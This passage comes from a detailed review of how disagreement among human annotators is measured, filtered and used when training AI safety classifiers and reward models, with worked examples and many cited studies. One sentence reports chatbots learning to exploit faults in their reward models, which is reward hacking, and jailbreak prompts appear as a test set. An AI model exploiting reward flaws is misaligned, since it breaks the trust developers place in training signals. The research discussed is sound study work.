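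Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested such filters on real data. They used DICES-350, including the annotators previously removed for low quality, and a survey of 207 crowd workers, of whom 40 had failed quality checks. They ranked annotators by MACE, by CrowdTruth's quality score and by average kappa with the others, then removed the lowest-ranked. On DICES, MACE and kappa helped slightly if they removed only the worst 2 to 4%. On the survey, no filter classified annotators more accurately than keeping everybody. Removing more than about 5% moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators, and CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers fastest.

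Most of the known low-quality annotators looked like everybody else. The few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, whereas the filters are better at catching random answers. This finding partly reflects how DICES defined low quality, since one criterion was giving every conversation the same label. It still matters in practice because, on a log where most replies are harmless, somebody who always clicks "safe" will agree with the majority more often than a careful annotator with unusual views.

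### Removing noise but keeping groups

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) changes one assumption of MACE. In its model, each item has a separate true label for each group of annotators, and a competent annotator gives their own group's label. An annotator who disagrees with both groups still looks careless. If the input to NUTMEG identifies the farmers, it can rate all ten annotators as fully competent and report two labels each for replies 1 and 5.

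Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, labelling 500 items with five labels per item. NUTMEG's competence estimates correlated with the annotators' true competence at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority's labels, while the older methods did worse as the groups disagreed more. But it needs many ratings per item when the minority is small. Five ratings per item gave 92% accuracy on the minority's labels when it made up 30% of annotators, but even 15 gave lower accuracy when it made up 10%. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement when the groups rarely disagreed, which is probably the usual case in ordinary chatbot traffic.

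The simulation favoured NUTMEG because everybody in a group shared one opinion, as the model assumes. On real ratings, with groups based on gender, age, race or education, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted judgements of politeness better than models trained on MACE's labels or on all the raw labels. There was no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that the groups didn't differ systematically on that task.

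NUTMEG's weak point is the choice of groups. If a project divided the ten annotators by gender, and each gender had three city dwellers and two farmers, NUTMEG would take the city dwellers' labels as the answer for both groups and again rate the farmers as careless. This could realistically happen, because demographics predict individual safety judgements poorly. Ivey and colleagues mention grouping people by their labelling behaviour instead, but did not test it. Such groups would need to be checked on new items, since an algorithm can always find clusters in noisy labels.

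### Asking the same person twice

The most direct way to measure noise is to have the same person label an item twice, which none of these models requires. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had bilingual annotators label 96 texts for hate speech and label them again two to eight weeks later, half of them in the other language. The 22 people who passed every attention check repeated their first answer 74.5% of the time (kappa 0.49), and changing the language made no clear difference. Individual rates ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. The lowest may reflect a fault in the data, since guessing would give about 50%.

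Annotators contradicted themselves 25.5% of the time and each other 35.8% of the time, so they contradicted themselves about 70% as often as they contradicted each other. If annotators had no lasting differences, the two rates would be about equal. Only the gap between them is evidence of stable differences, and a project that collects one label per item from each person can't measure it. The majority vote was more consistent than the individuals, with 88.4% of its verdicts unchanged.

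Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, found much the same in four other tasks, where annotators agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time and with each other 66.7% of the time. They propose using the two figures together. Annotators who are consistent but disagree with each other probably have different perspectives. If they are also inconsistent, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or their work is poor.

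This guess is sensible, but the researchers' own test did not support it. Two experts marked items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and these categories showed no significant relationship with either kind of agreement (p = 0.26). The test was too weak to refute the idea, because the experts agreed poorly with each other (kappas from 0.02 to 0.47) and only 16 annotators took part. A more basic problem is that an annotator can misunderstand the task consistently. Cleo judges the user's question every time, which will look like a firm opinion.

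Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one annotator gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of requests, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

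In PluriHarms, 36% of ratings of similar requests reportedly differed by at least 15 points. But in four of the seven pairs compared, one request was meaningfully worse than the other, so some of those ratings should have differed. The three pairs with equivalent meanings give a better estimate of unwarranted differences, with 29% of ratings differing by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

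Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical PRISM exchanges by cause:

| Cause | Cases | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion, as with the greeting | 25 | Drop the rating or give it less weight |
| An opinion made up on the spot, which depends on what the annotator happens to notice | 14 | Ask a better question |
| A misreading or a confusing task | 4 | Fix the form or screen annotators |
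| A real opinion that hasn't settled | 1 | Keep it as evidence of values |

The categories are useful, but the counts show less than they seem to. The researchers chose between "no opinion" and "made up on the spot" largely by whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about, so the greetings' placement under "no opinion" follows from that rule and isn't a finding.

Filtering out the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness. Strict annotators may instead look consistent because their ratings sit near the top of the scale, since somebody who rates nearly every request above 90 has little room to differ from their own earlier rating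 by 15 points. In that case, the filter may be selecting for strictness. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Until somebody shows that it does, it is safer to use repeated ratings to measure noise than to decide whose labels to keep.

### Fatigue, distress and working conditions

Some changes in a person's labels may follow a pattern. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress or distressing material shifts what annotators prefer, perhaps towards replies that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction *f* of labels comes from people in such a state, and the state raises their probability of preferring a reply by *δ*, the overall preference becomes

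$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the preference without the strain. With *f* = 20% and *δ* = 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 points, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove it.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet shown that this happens in preference labelling. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore propose an audit using records a labelling firm could keep: the length of each session, the gaps between judgements, and the share of disturbing items an annotator has recently seen. Labels that drift during a session, or change for many annotators at once after a change in their work, would support the hypothesis. It would lose support if labels stayed stable after accounting for the topic, the chatbot version and changes to the instructions.

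Annotators may label differently late in a session because they are tired or because they receive different tasks, and records alone can't separate the two. A small experiment could do so by randomly placing the same items near the start of some sessions and near the end of others. If reply D gets more "safe" labels in the last half-hour, neither the policy nor the annotators' values explain the difference.

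More ordinary working conditions can also cause errors. The Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. More than half of the 69% whose jobs set an expected time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described having five paid minutes to check a video that could last three hours. Only 14% found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear, and 36% called their training ineffective. 13% said they were never assigned tasks for which they lacked training.

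The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. The survey also didn't measure label quality. But the conditions it describes would produce recognisable patterns. If annotators are short of time, they should disagree more on long conversations and less when they get more paid time. If instructions keep changing, labels will shift on the dates of the revisions. A project should check for both patterns before it attributes disagreement to values, and it needs each label's timestamp and instruction version to check.

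### Asking for reasons

Annotators can also explain their own labels. Interviews with the psychiatrists revealed different clinical outlooks, and the comments in DIVE showed that people were rating prompts as well as images. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and found from annotators' explanations that they had often judged different parts of the content. On about 13% of items, people who chose the same label had understood the text differently, so an item can be unclear even when annotators agree on its label. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that annotators who gave the same type of reason usually also chose the same label.

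Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, used annotators' explanations to find labelling errors. Four annotators labelled 500 items in the same kind of task and wrote a sentence to justify each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and marked which ones made sense. A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepts their own explanation.

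Annotators rejected about 11% of their own explanations. Removing these raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and keeping only the explanations that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. After annotators withdrew their own mistakes, the items still had 1.5 valid labels on average. Much of the disagreement therefore did not come from carelessness, and a second look could not remove it.

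The method is slow, at about 41 hours per annotator for 500 items. It also can't fully distinguish annotators who correct a mistake from those who change their minds after reading a good argument. This matters more when labelling harm than when labelling logic. An annotator who withdraws an "unsafe" label for reply D after reading three defences of it may have noticed an error or may have given in. Keeping the explanations anonymous and having people judge them alone, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, reduces social pressure. An open discussion is quicker and helps to find unclear rules, but a confident speaker can sway the others, so a project should save everyone's labels before the discussion starts.

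People's accounts of their own reasons can also be wrong. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't report how they reached a decision and supply a plausible reason afterwards. This is their main argument for learning rules from labels instead. But learned rules can be wrong too, and they can't show what an annotator thought a word in the policy meant.

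The two approaches work best together. The project can use the learned rules to find the few conversations on which annotators differ in an interesting way, and an interviewer can ask about those. The project can then test an annotator's explanation by editing the conversation. If an annotator says that reply A is unsafe because it names a drug without a dose, the project can show them a version with a safe dose. If they still call it unsafe, the missing dose was not the whole reason.

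## Training and testing models on labels that disagree

A project can correct its annotators' mistakes and rewrite unclear rules, but some disagreement will remain, and the developer still has to train a model on it. Take the eight replies about animals that six city dwellers and four farmers labelled. Reply 5 suggests letting a dog run loose near sheep. All four farmers called it unsafe, and all six city dwellers called it safe. The developer could use those ten labels in several ways:

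| Method | What the model learns about reply 5 | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe | The minority is mistaken, or the larger group should decide |
| Any-group veto | Unsafe | Blocking a harmless reply costs much less than passing a harmful one |
| Soft label | 40% unsafe | The mix of annotators matches the mix of people whose views should count |
| One predictor per annotator | Six "safe" labels and four "unsafe" ones, each tied to a person | Each annotator has labelled enough items to be predictable |
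| Jury of chosen composition | Unsafe, if farmers hold most of the seats | Somebody has the authority to allot the seats |
| Score with a spread | A middling score with a wide spread | The spread comes from people's views and not from their mistakes |
| Protection of the worst-off group | It depends on how much each group would lose | Losses to different groups are comparable |

A model trained on majority-vote labels learns to treat the farmers' view as a mistake only because there are fewer farmers. Munir and colleagues conclude from their review that the majority view is typically Western, White and male, though this depends on who the annotators are.

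Letting any group veto a reply protects the farmers. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had rules that flagged items the overall majority had called safe, and they want safety policies to account for such items, though they don't propose a veto. But a veto also makes it more likely that a harmless reply will be rejected by chance. Suppose there are ten groups of five annotators, and each annotator has a 20% chance of objecting to a harmless reply. A majority of any one group will object 6% of the time, but at least one of the ten groups will have a majority that objects 45% of the time. With 25 annotators per group, the second figure falls below 1%. A project that can't afford groups of that size shouldn't use a veto.

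A soft label keeps the shares. If *p* is the model's predicted probability of "unsafe", training on reply 5 minimises

$$L = -\left[0.4 \log p + 0.6 \log (1-p)\right]$$

which is lowest at *p* = 0.4. Training on the ten labels separately, without saying who gave them, has the same effect. But a filter has to pass or block the reply, so somebody must still choose a threshold. At 50%, the filter passes reply 5, exactly as majority vote would. At 30%, it blocks the reply. Soft labels let the developer postpone this choice and change it later without collecting new labels.

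### Whether soft labels make classifiers better

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, compared three of these methods on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They trained one classifier on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. For the third classifier, they averaged the predictions from all the outputs.

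| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on posts with unanimous labels | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about posts split between "hateful" and "offensive" | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can repair the damage and that projects must change how they collect labels, for instance by using a graded harm scale. The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because they scored every classifier against the majority label, which they consider unreliable on disputed posts. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive, and three of them split two to one, the majority label will be "hateful" only 60% of the time. A classifier that always predicted the view most annotators would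 hold would therefore score 60% on such posts, barely more than these classifiers did.

The last row is more informative because it shows that the classifier trained on majority labels was on average 71% confident in its wrong answers, although the annotators had been divided. Soft labels reduced this overconfidence without lowering accuracy. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest that a developer could use the better-calibrated scores to send uncertain posts to a human moderator.

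They also acknowledge that averaging the 106 outputs pools the annotators again, which removes much of the point of predicting them separately.

### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) keep the predictions separate until somebody decides whose should count. They criticize soft labels because knowing that 40% of people would object doesn't reveal who those people are or why they object.

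In the Stanford toxicity data, crowd workers rated comments from 0 to 4. A model trained on these ratings predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment, based on the text, the annotator's past ratings and the annotator's demographic groups. The person running the classifier then chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The software randomly picks annotators who fit that makeup and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result. The makeup can vary with the subject, so a comment about religion could go to a jury with more religious members.

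Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries in this way. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied by default. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everybody.

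The 14% shows how often the composition of the jury matters. Whether the new verdicts are better depends on whether one accepts the moderators' choice of jurors. Having to defend that choice is both a difficulty and a strength of the method, since nobody had to defend the mix of annotators behind a majority vote. Allotting seats by demographic group ensures less representation than it seems to, because members of a group differ so much. Gordon and colleagues partly avoid this problem by predicting each annotator's ratings, because people's past ratings are a better guide to their views than their demographic group is, as predictions on PluriHarms also showed. The method needs a dataset that records who gave each label and the characteristics that the juries will use. HateXplain has no demographic information, so nobody could use it to build a jury by demographic group.

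### What pooling does to a ranking

Reward models, which learn from comparisons between replies, pool annotators in a less obvious way. Suppose a chatbot can answer the question about the neighbour's dog with reply A, which names an antihistamine, reply B, which refuses and suggests talking to the owner, or reply D, which changes the subject. Sixty per cent of annotators want help and rank A over B over D. The other 40% think it wrong to sedate somebody else's dog, and rank B over D over A. The table gives the share who prefer the reply in each row to the one in each column:

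| | Over A | Over B | Over D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Reply B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| Reply D | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

Reply A beats each of the others by a majority. But ranking the replies by average win rate, a voting rule called the Borda count, puts B first, because everybody prefers B to D.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a standard reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count. In this example, the fitted model scores B about 0.31 higher than A, so it predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

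The theorem requires the developer to use the standard Bradley–Terry model given at the start and to have unlimited data. The reward model must be free to give each reply any score, apart from a penalty on large scores. Annotators must also compare every pair of replies equally often, which matters in practice. If they compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared either with D, A would come first. A would also come first if D were not a candidate, so a poor reply that the chatbot may never give can determine which of two good replies it learns to prefer. Real datasets rarely meet all these conditions, so the theorem is best read as describing a tendency of pooled training rather than predicting how a particular model will behave.

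B, the Borda winner, may be a reasonable choice. Nobody ranks B last, while 40% of annotators rank A last, and many developers would be happy with B. But the developer didn't choose this rule and probably doesn't know that the reward model follows it.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The reward model learns to omit the grants, which slightly benefits the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. The model's ranking of replies matches their average benefit if annotators' individual differences follow the same random pattern for every reply, but this example violates that condition. The researchers prove that no method can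 always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

Annotators may also gain by misreporting their preferences. If more than a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer D to B, B's total would fall below 1.2 and A would win. Crowd workers who see one pair at a time have little reason to try this, but an organised group of users could do it through a chatbot's feedback buttons.

Forced choices also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysians accept or reject each of three replies to a prompt instead of picking a winner. For a prompt asking when the country became independent, a participant could accept both 1957, when Malaya did, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Three participants judged each prompt, and for 85 of 107 prompts (79%), two or more replies were each accepted by at least two of them. Chua and colleagues attribute this to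 Malaysia's coexisting cultural perspectives. But participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The study is still a good argument for asking whether each reply is acceptable, because recording only the winner doesn't distinguish an unacceptable reply from a good runner-up.

### Protecting the worst-off group

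If a project measures how satisfied people are with each reply, it can choose the reply that gets the highest score from its least satisfied group. Suppose A's supporters rate A 10 out of 10 and B 2, while the others rate A 0 and B 9. The average is 6.0 for A and 4.8 for B, so a developer who maximises the average picks A. The lowest group score is 0 for A and 2 for B, so a developer who protects the worst-off group picks B. The MaxMin-RLHF method trains chatbots to maximise the lowest group score.

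This would help the students who need Pell Grants. It also requires the developer to identify the groups and to assume that a rating of 2 from one group means the same as a 2 from another, although people use scales differently. With many small groups, the one with the lowest average will often be one that happened to include two or three harsh raters.

### Reward models that output a spread

A reward model can also keep disagreement by predicting a range of scores for each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's early preference data. For half of the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful reply, and for the other half the less harmful one. The combined data didn't tell the reward model which question an annotator had answered. The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply:

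| Reward model trained on the combined data | Scored the harmful reply higher | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked by the pessimistic end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range didn't help by itself, and made the reward model somewhat easier to fool. The improvement came from ranking replies by the bottom 1% of their range, which penalises replies that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. This acts as a softer version of the veto, but it also penalises replies whose range is wide because annotators were careless. In this dataset the spread came from mixing two instruction sheets, which the project could have avoided by recording which one each annotator used.

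Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, examine what a reward model can learn about the spread. A standard model can record a split vote only as a small gap between two scores, whatever the reason for the split. A variance-aware model gives each reply a mean *r* and a spread *s*, and predicts

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

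where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A 60–40 split could now mean a small gap between replies with narrow spreads or a large gap between replies with wide ones. Doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons alone can't fix the scale.

The proposed solution is to ask two further questions about each reply: does it clear a low bar, and does it clear a high one? If the bars are at *τ*₁ and *τ*₂, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the normal scores for the shares of "yes" answers, then

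$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

For example, with the bars at 0 and 1:

| | Clears the low bar | Clears the high bar | Mean | Spread | Bottom 10% lies below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 70% | 55% | 1.3 | 2.5 | −1.9 |
| Reply B | 90% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0 |

More people think A is good than B, but more people also find A unacceptable. A developer who looks only at the means would choose A, and a cautious developer would choose B.

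Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with split votes. When trained on one of these, MultiPref, a standard model reached 71.7% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench with soft labels and 75.9% with majority labels. A variance-aware model reached 73.2% without the extra questions and 78.4 to 82.1% with them, depending on the version. When the researchers used the reward models to train a chatbot, the majority-label models and the variance-aware models without the extra questions deteriorated quickly, as the chatbot learned to exploit their faults.

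These results don't yet show that modelling disagreement improves the models, because the improved models also learned from labels that the others lacked. The answers to the two extra questions came from an existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model, not from people. The model scored the replies, and the researchers turned the scores into "yes" and "no". On another benchmark, PPE-P, the two versions trained with DeepSeek's labels scored 56.3% and 58.2% after training on MultiPref, slightly below the 59.3% of the plain soft-label model. For the spread to represent people, a project would have to ask its annotators both questions. Their answers would also show whether the less preferred reply in a comparison was acceptable. The annotators might not need to answer the extra questions for every reply, since half of the additional labels worked nearly as well as all of them.

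### What 53% less toxicity means

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete experiment on these choices. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot replies on five dimensions, using a five-point scale, which gave 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 replies answered prompts related to gender and came from a model without safety training, so that some would be offensive. On average, 3.1 people rated each reply, and they gave differing ratings in 85% of cases.

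The differences between groups depended on the dimension:

| Dimension | Group and comparison | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men, compared with women | 18% lower |
| Stereotypical bias | Men, compared with women | 21% lower |
| Sensitivity and openness | Conservatives, compared with liberals | 28% higher |
| | Black participants, compared with White | 58% higher |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives, compared with liberals | 27% higher |
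| | Black participants, compared with White | 44% higher |
| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | 41% lower |

Ali and colleagues write that men rated replies "18% less toxic", but the 18% is a difference in odds. If women called the replies toxic in 40% of their ratings, men would do so in about 35% of theirs. The researchers estimated 70 differences between groups, and the two between conservatives and liberals would no longer be statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all 70.

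The researchers then fine-tuned seven small open models on the toxicity ratings, using direct preference optimization and five ways of handling disagreement. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the resulting replies from 0 to 1. The table shows the change compared with the untuned models:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All of them, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average for each reply | −0.229 |
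| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only replies with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The headline figure of 53% means that the first reduction was 53% larger than the third (0.242/0.158 = 1.53), not that replies were 53% less toxic. The two methods differed by 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a safety signal that majority vote discards. The second row casts doubt on this, because averaging also combines the ratings into one number, yet it worked about as well as keeping every rating. The problem is more likely to be the use of majority vote on a five-point scale. With three raters and five options, ties must have been common, and the researchers broke them at random. That would explain why majority vote did hardly better than picking one rater at random. Requiring unanimity did worst, but it left only about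 15% of the replies for training. These results don't show how majority vote would do on a yes/no question with an odd number of raters, where ties can't occur.

The other headline result, that five-point scales were 22% more effective than binary ones, comes from comparing reductions of 0.242 and 0.198. All participants used the five-point scale. The researchers later converted the ratings to "agree" and "disagree" and dropped the neutral ones, so the binary models also had less data. People who face a yes/no question may not answer as the conversion assumes. The result supports keeping graded ratings that a project already has, but it is weaker evidence about which scale to offer annotators. Some projects do discard graded ratings. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), for example, reduced a four-point harm scale to two labels before training its safety classifier, with a kappa of 0.55 on prompts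 chosen for being borderline.

How the researchers merged the ratings mattered more than whose ratings the models learned from. Training on women's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.035 more than training on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or on White participants' instead of Black participants', raised emotional awareness scores by just under 0.05. These scores also came from GPT-4o-mini, so they reflect which group's standard is closer to its own, not which group judges emotion best. The training method had a larger effect. When the models learned both dimensions at once, direct preference optimization cut toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, cut it by 0.020.

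GPT-4o-mini agreed with two human experts on 85% of 50 replies, which is high enough for comparing average toxicity. But everybody in the study could share the goal of low toxicity, so the experiment shows which ratings work best for reducing it, not whether the models treat people with different views more fairly.

### Testing against people who disagree

The usual test counts how often a model matches the majority label, which can make a task look solved even when annotators disagree about it. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 against merged labels, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Counting the outvoted annotators as well lowered the score to 0.73, though no classifier could have satisfied every annotator, since they disagreed with each other.

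*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with two tasks. In one, systems predict the share of annotators who chose each answer. In the other, they predict each named annotator's answer and are scored on the average error per annotator. Two of the teams did the first task by predicting individual annotators' answers and adding up the results.

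For unordered labels, the organisers measure the distance between predicted and actual shares by adding up the gaps, like the total variation used earlier to choose the number of ratings. For scales, they use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted votes would have to move to match the actual ones. If everybody rates a reply 2, the error is one point for predicting 3 and three points for predicting 5, whereas adding up the gaps would score both mistakes the same. The organisers stopped using cross-entropy, the formula that soft-label training minimises, as a test score because it can give a perfect prediction a worse score than an imperfect one. A perfect prediction for an item that splits people 60–40 scores 0.67, where lower is better, while a 90% prediction for a unanimous item scores 0.11.

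A small distance doesn't guarantee fair decisions. Suppose one filter copies the majority label for all eight replies about animals, and another predicts the exact share of "unsafe" votes and blocks whatever exceeds 50%:

| Test | Filter that copies the majority | Filter that predicts the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 100% | 100% |
| Average distance from the shares | 0.2 | 0 |
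| City dwellers' unsafe replies that it passes | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Farmers' unsafe replies that it passes | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The second filter describes the annotators perfectly but treats the farmers the same way as the first. A project therefore needs to test the filter's decisions for each group as well as its predicted shares. For each group, the project can report how many replies the filter passed even though most members called them unsafe, and how many it blocked even though most called them safe. The project should choose the groups in advance and collect enough ratings from each.

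### Whether disagreement is worth keeping for its own sake

Most arguments for keeping disagreement rest on the claim that it improves models. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that researchers first treated variation as noise and then as a useful signal, and should now treat it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). In their view, the data that shape chatbots should represent the range of human values, whether or not this improves a benchmark score, because chatbots influence what people decide and believe. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were plain errors.

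Soft labels didn't raise accuracy on HateXplain. A developer who valued disagreement only as a signal could reasonably have gone back to majority vote, while one who valued it in itself would have kept the soft labels. The main recommendations that follow are to recruit annotators as carefully as survey respondents and to publish every annotator's labels.

It is harder to say how a model should use labels that disagree. Some annotators will see nothing wrong with reply C, which says that people from the neighbours' country have never known how to treat animals. Their judgement is sincere rather than careless, so it counts as human label variation. Keeping their labels shows the developer how common the view is, but giving the view a proportional share of the reward would train the chatbot to express it. Presumably the people who hold different views deserve respect, but respecting them doesn't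 require letting every view shape the model.

Xu and colleagues suggest measuring how closely a model's outputs match the spread of human answers. A filter that literally matched this spread would block reply 5 four times in ten and pass it the other six. Users would get different treatment for the same reply for no reason, and they could not find out what the rule was or appeal against it. The developer therefore needs one rule for the filter, as in prescriptive annotation.

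Xu and colleagues accept that some settings need a single decision. Their example is a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote but publishes the dissenting opinions so that later judges can use them. They also propose measuring "minority regret", which is how much worse a model serves a minority group than a model built for that group would. A developer could calculate and publish this for a filter with only one rule.

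The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different stages of the work. A chatbot asked about Malaysian independence can give both dates and explain the difference. A filter has to pick one answer, but its developer can still keep the losing votes. Keeping them takes little effort beyond protecting annotators' privacy, and nobody can recover them from a majority label. A developer who decides to pass reply 5 would still have the four farmers' objections on file, and could retrain the filter under a different rule without asking anyone to label the replies again.

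## Using language models as annotators

Keeping every annotator's label costs little, but collecting the labels is expensive, so many projects now use language models instead of people. A model can apply a written policy, as a prescriptive annotator does, or it can estimate how a group of people would answer, in place of descriptive annotators. Doing the first well is no evidence that a model can do the second. For example, a model may perfectly apply a rule about sedating animals but still predict farmers' opinions badly.

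### Applying a 300-line policy

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, argue that models are better than people at the first job. At the technology company Cisco, they write a long document, called a constitution, for each category of harm. The harassment constitution has over 300 lines. It defines a conversation as harassment only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, and it also settles borderline cases and gives worked examples.

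A model reads the whole document along with each conversation and assigns two yes/no labels. *Intent* records whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and *content* records whether harmful material appeared.

Models also help to improve the document. Models from different companies label the same conversations. When they disagree, an AI tool traces the disagreement to a passage in the document and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects.

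To compare models with people, Berlin and Swanda used 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Three people and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) worked from the same constitutions. The table shows how often each trio failed to agree unanimously about intent:

| Category | People, per 1,000 | Models, per 1,000 | Approximate number of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
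| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 | 118 against 33 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 | 17 against 15 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 | 9 against 5 |

The difference for harassment is about two conversations. The large gap for non-violent crime may come mostly from one rule in the constitution, which covers piracy. Three of the project's four annotators did not flag a request for help downloading a copyrighted film, and Berlin and Swanda count 100 similar cases. If the fourth, who flagged them, was among the three people compared, these cases account for all but about 18 of the 118 splits. A pilot with feedback might then have closed the gap.

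Berlin and Swanda also examined the 91 cases in which the human majority and the model majority disagreed, and found two systematic human errors. Human annotators picked only one category for a conversation that belonged in several, for example by marking it as financial harm but not as non-violent crime. They also reacted to alarming words without working through the rules, such as when they marked a death threat as harassment although it had no identifiable target.

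Both errors are operational failures, and the form may have contributed to the first. The models judged one category at a time, so they could not make that mistake. Berlin and Swanda argue that a constitution is too long for a person to keep in mind, which is plausible, but their comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the form. The team had also repeatedly edited the constitutions to make models agree, but had not edited them to make people agree.

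A narrower definition can raise agreement too. On WildChat, a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent 22.9 times per 1,000 when they used a one-paragraph definition, and 0.4 times when they used the constitution. Berlin and Swanda attribute the drop to the constitution's explicit exclusions, such as hostility towards the chatbot. But exclusions also leave fewer conversations to flag, which can lower the disagreement rate by itself.

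The first harassment constitution used a narrow definition that excluded political criticism of public figures. Models using it did not flag 26 HarmBench conversations that people had labelled as harassment. Seventeen of these were requests to invent defamatory content about named politicians. All four human annotators had flagged 23 of the 26. A later version still missed 48% of the conversations that people considered harassment. The policy's owner has to decide whether to follow the human labels or the constitution when they conflict, because agreement among the models only shows that they apply the constitution in the same way.

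### A consistent model can still be wrong

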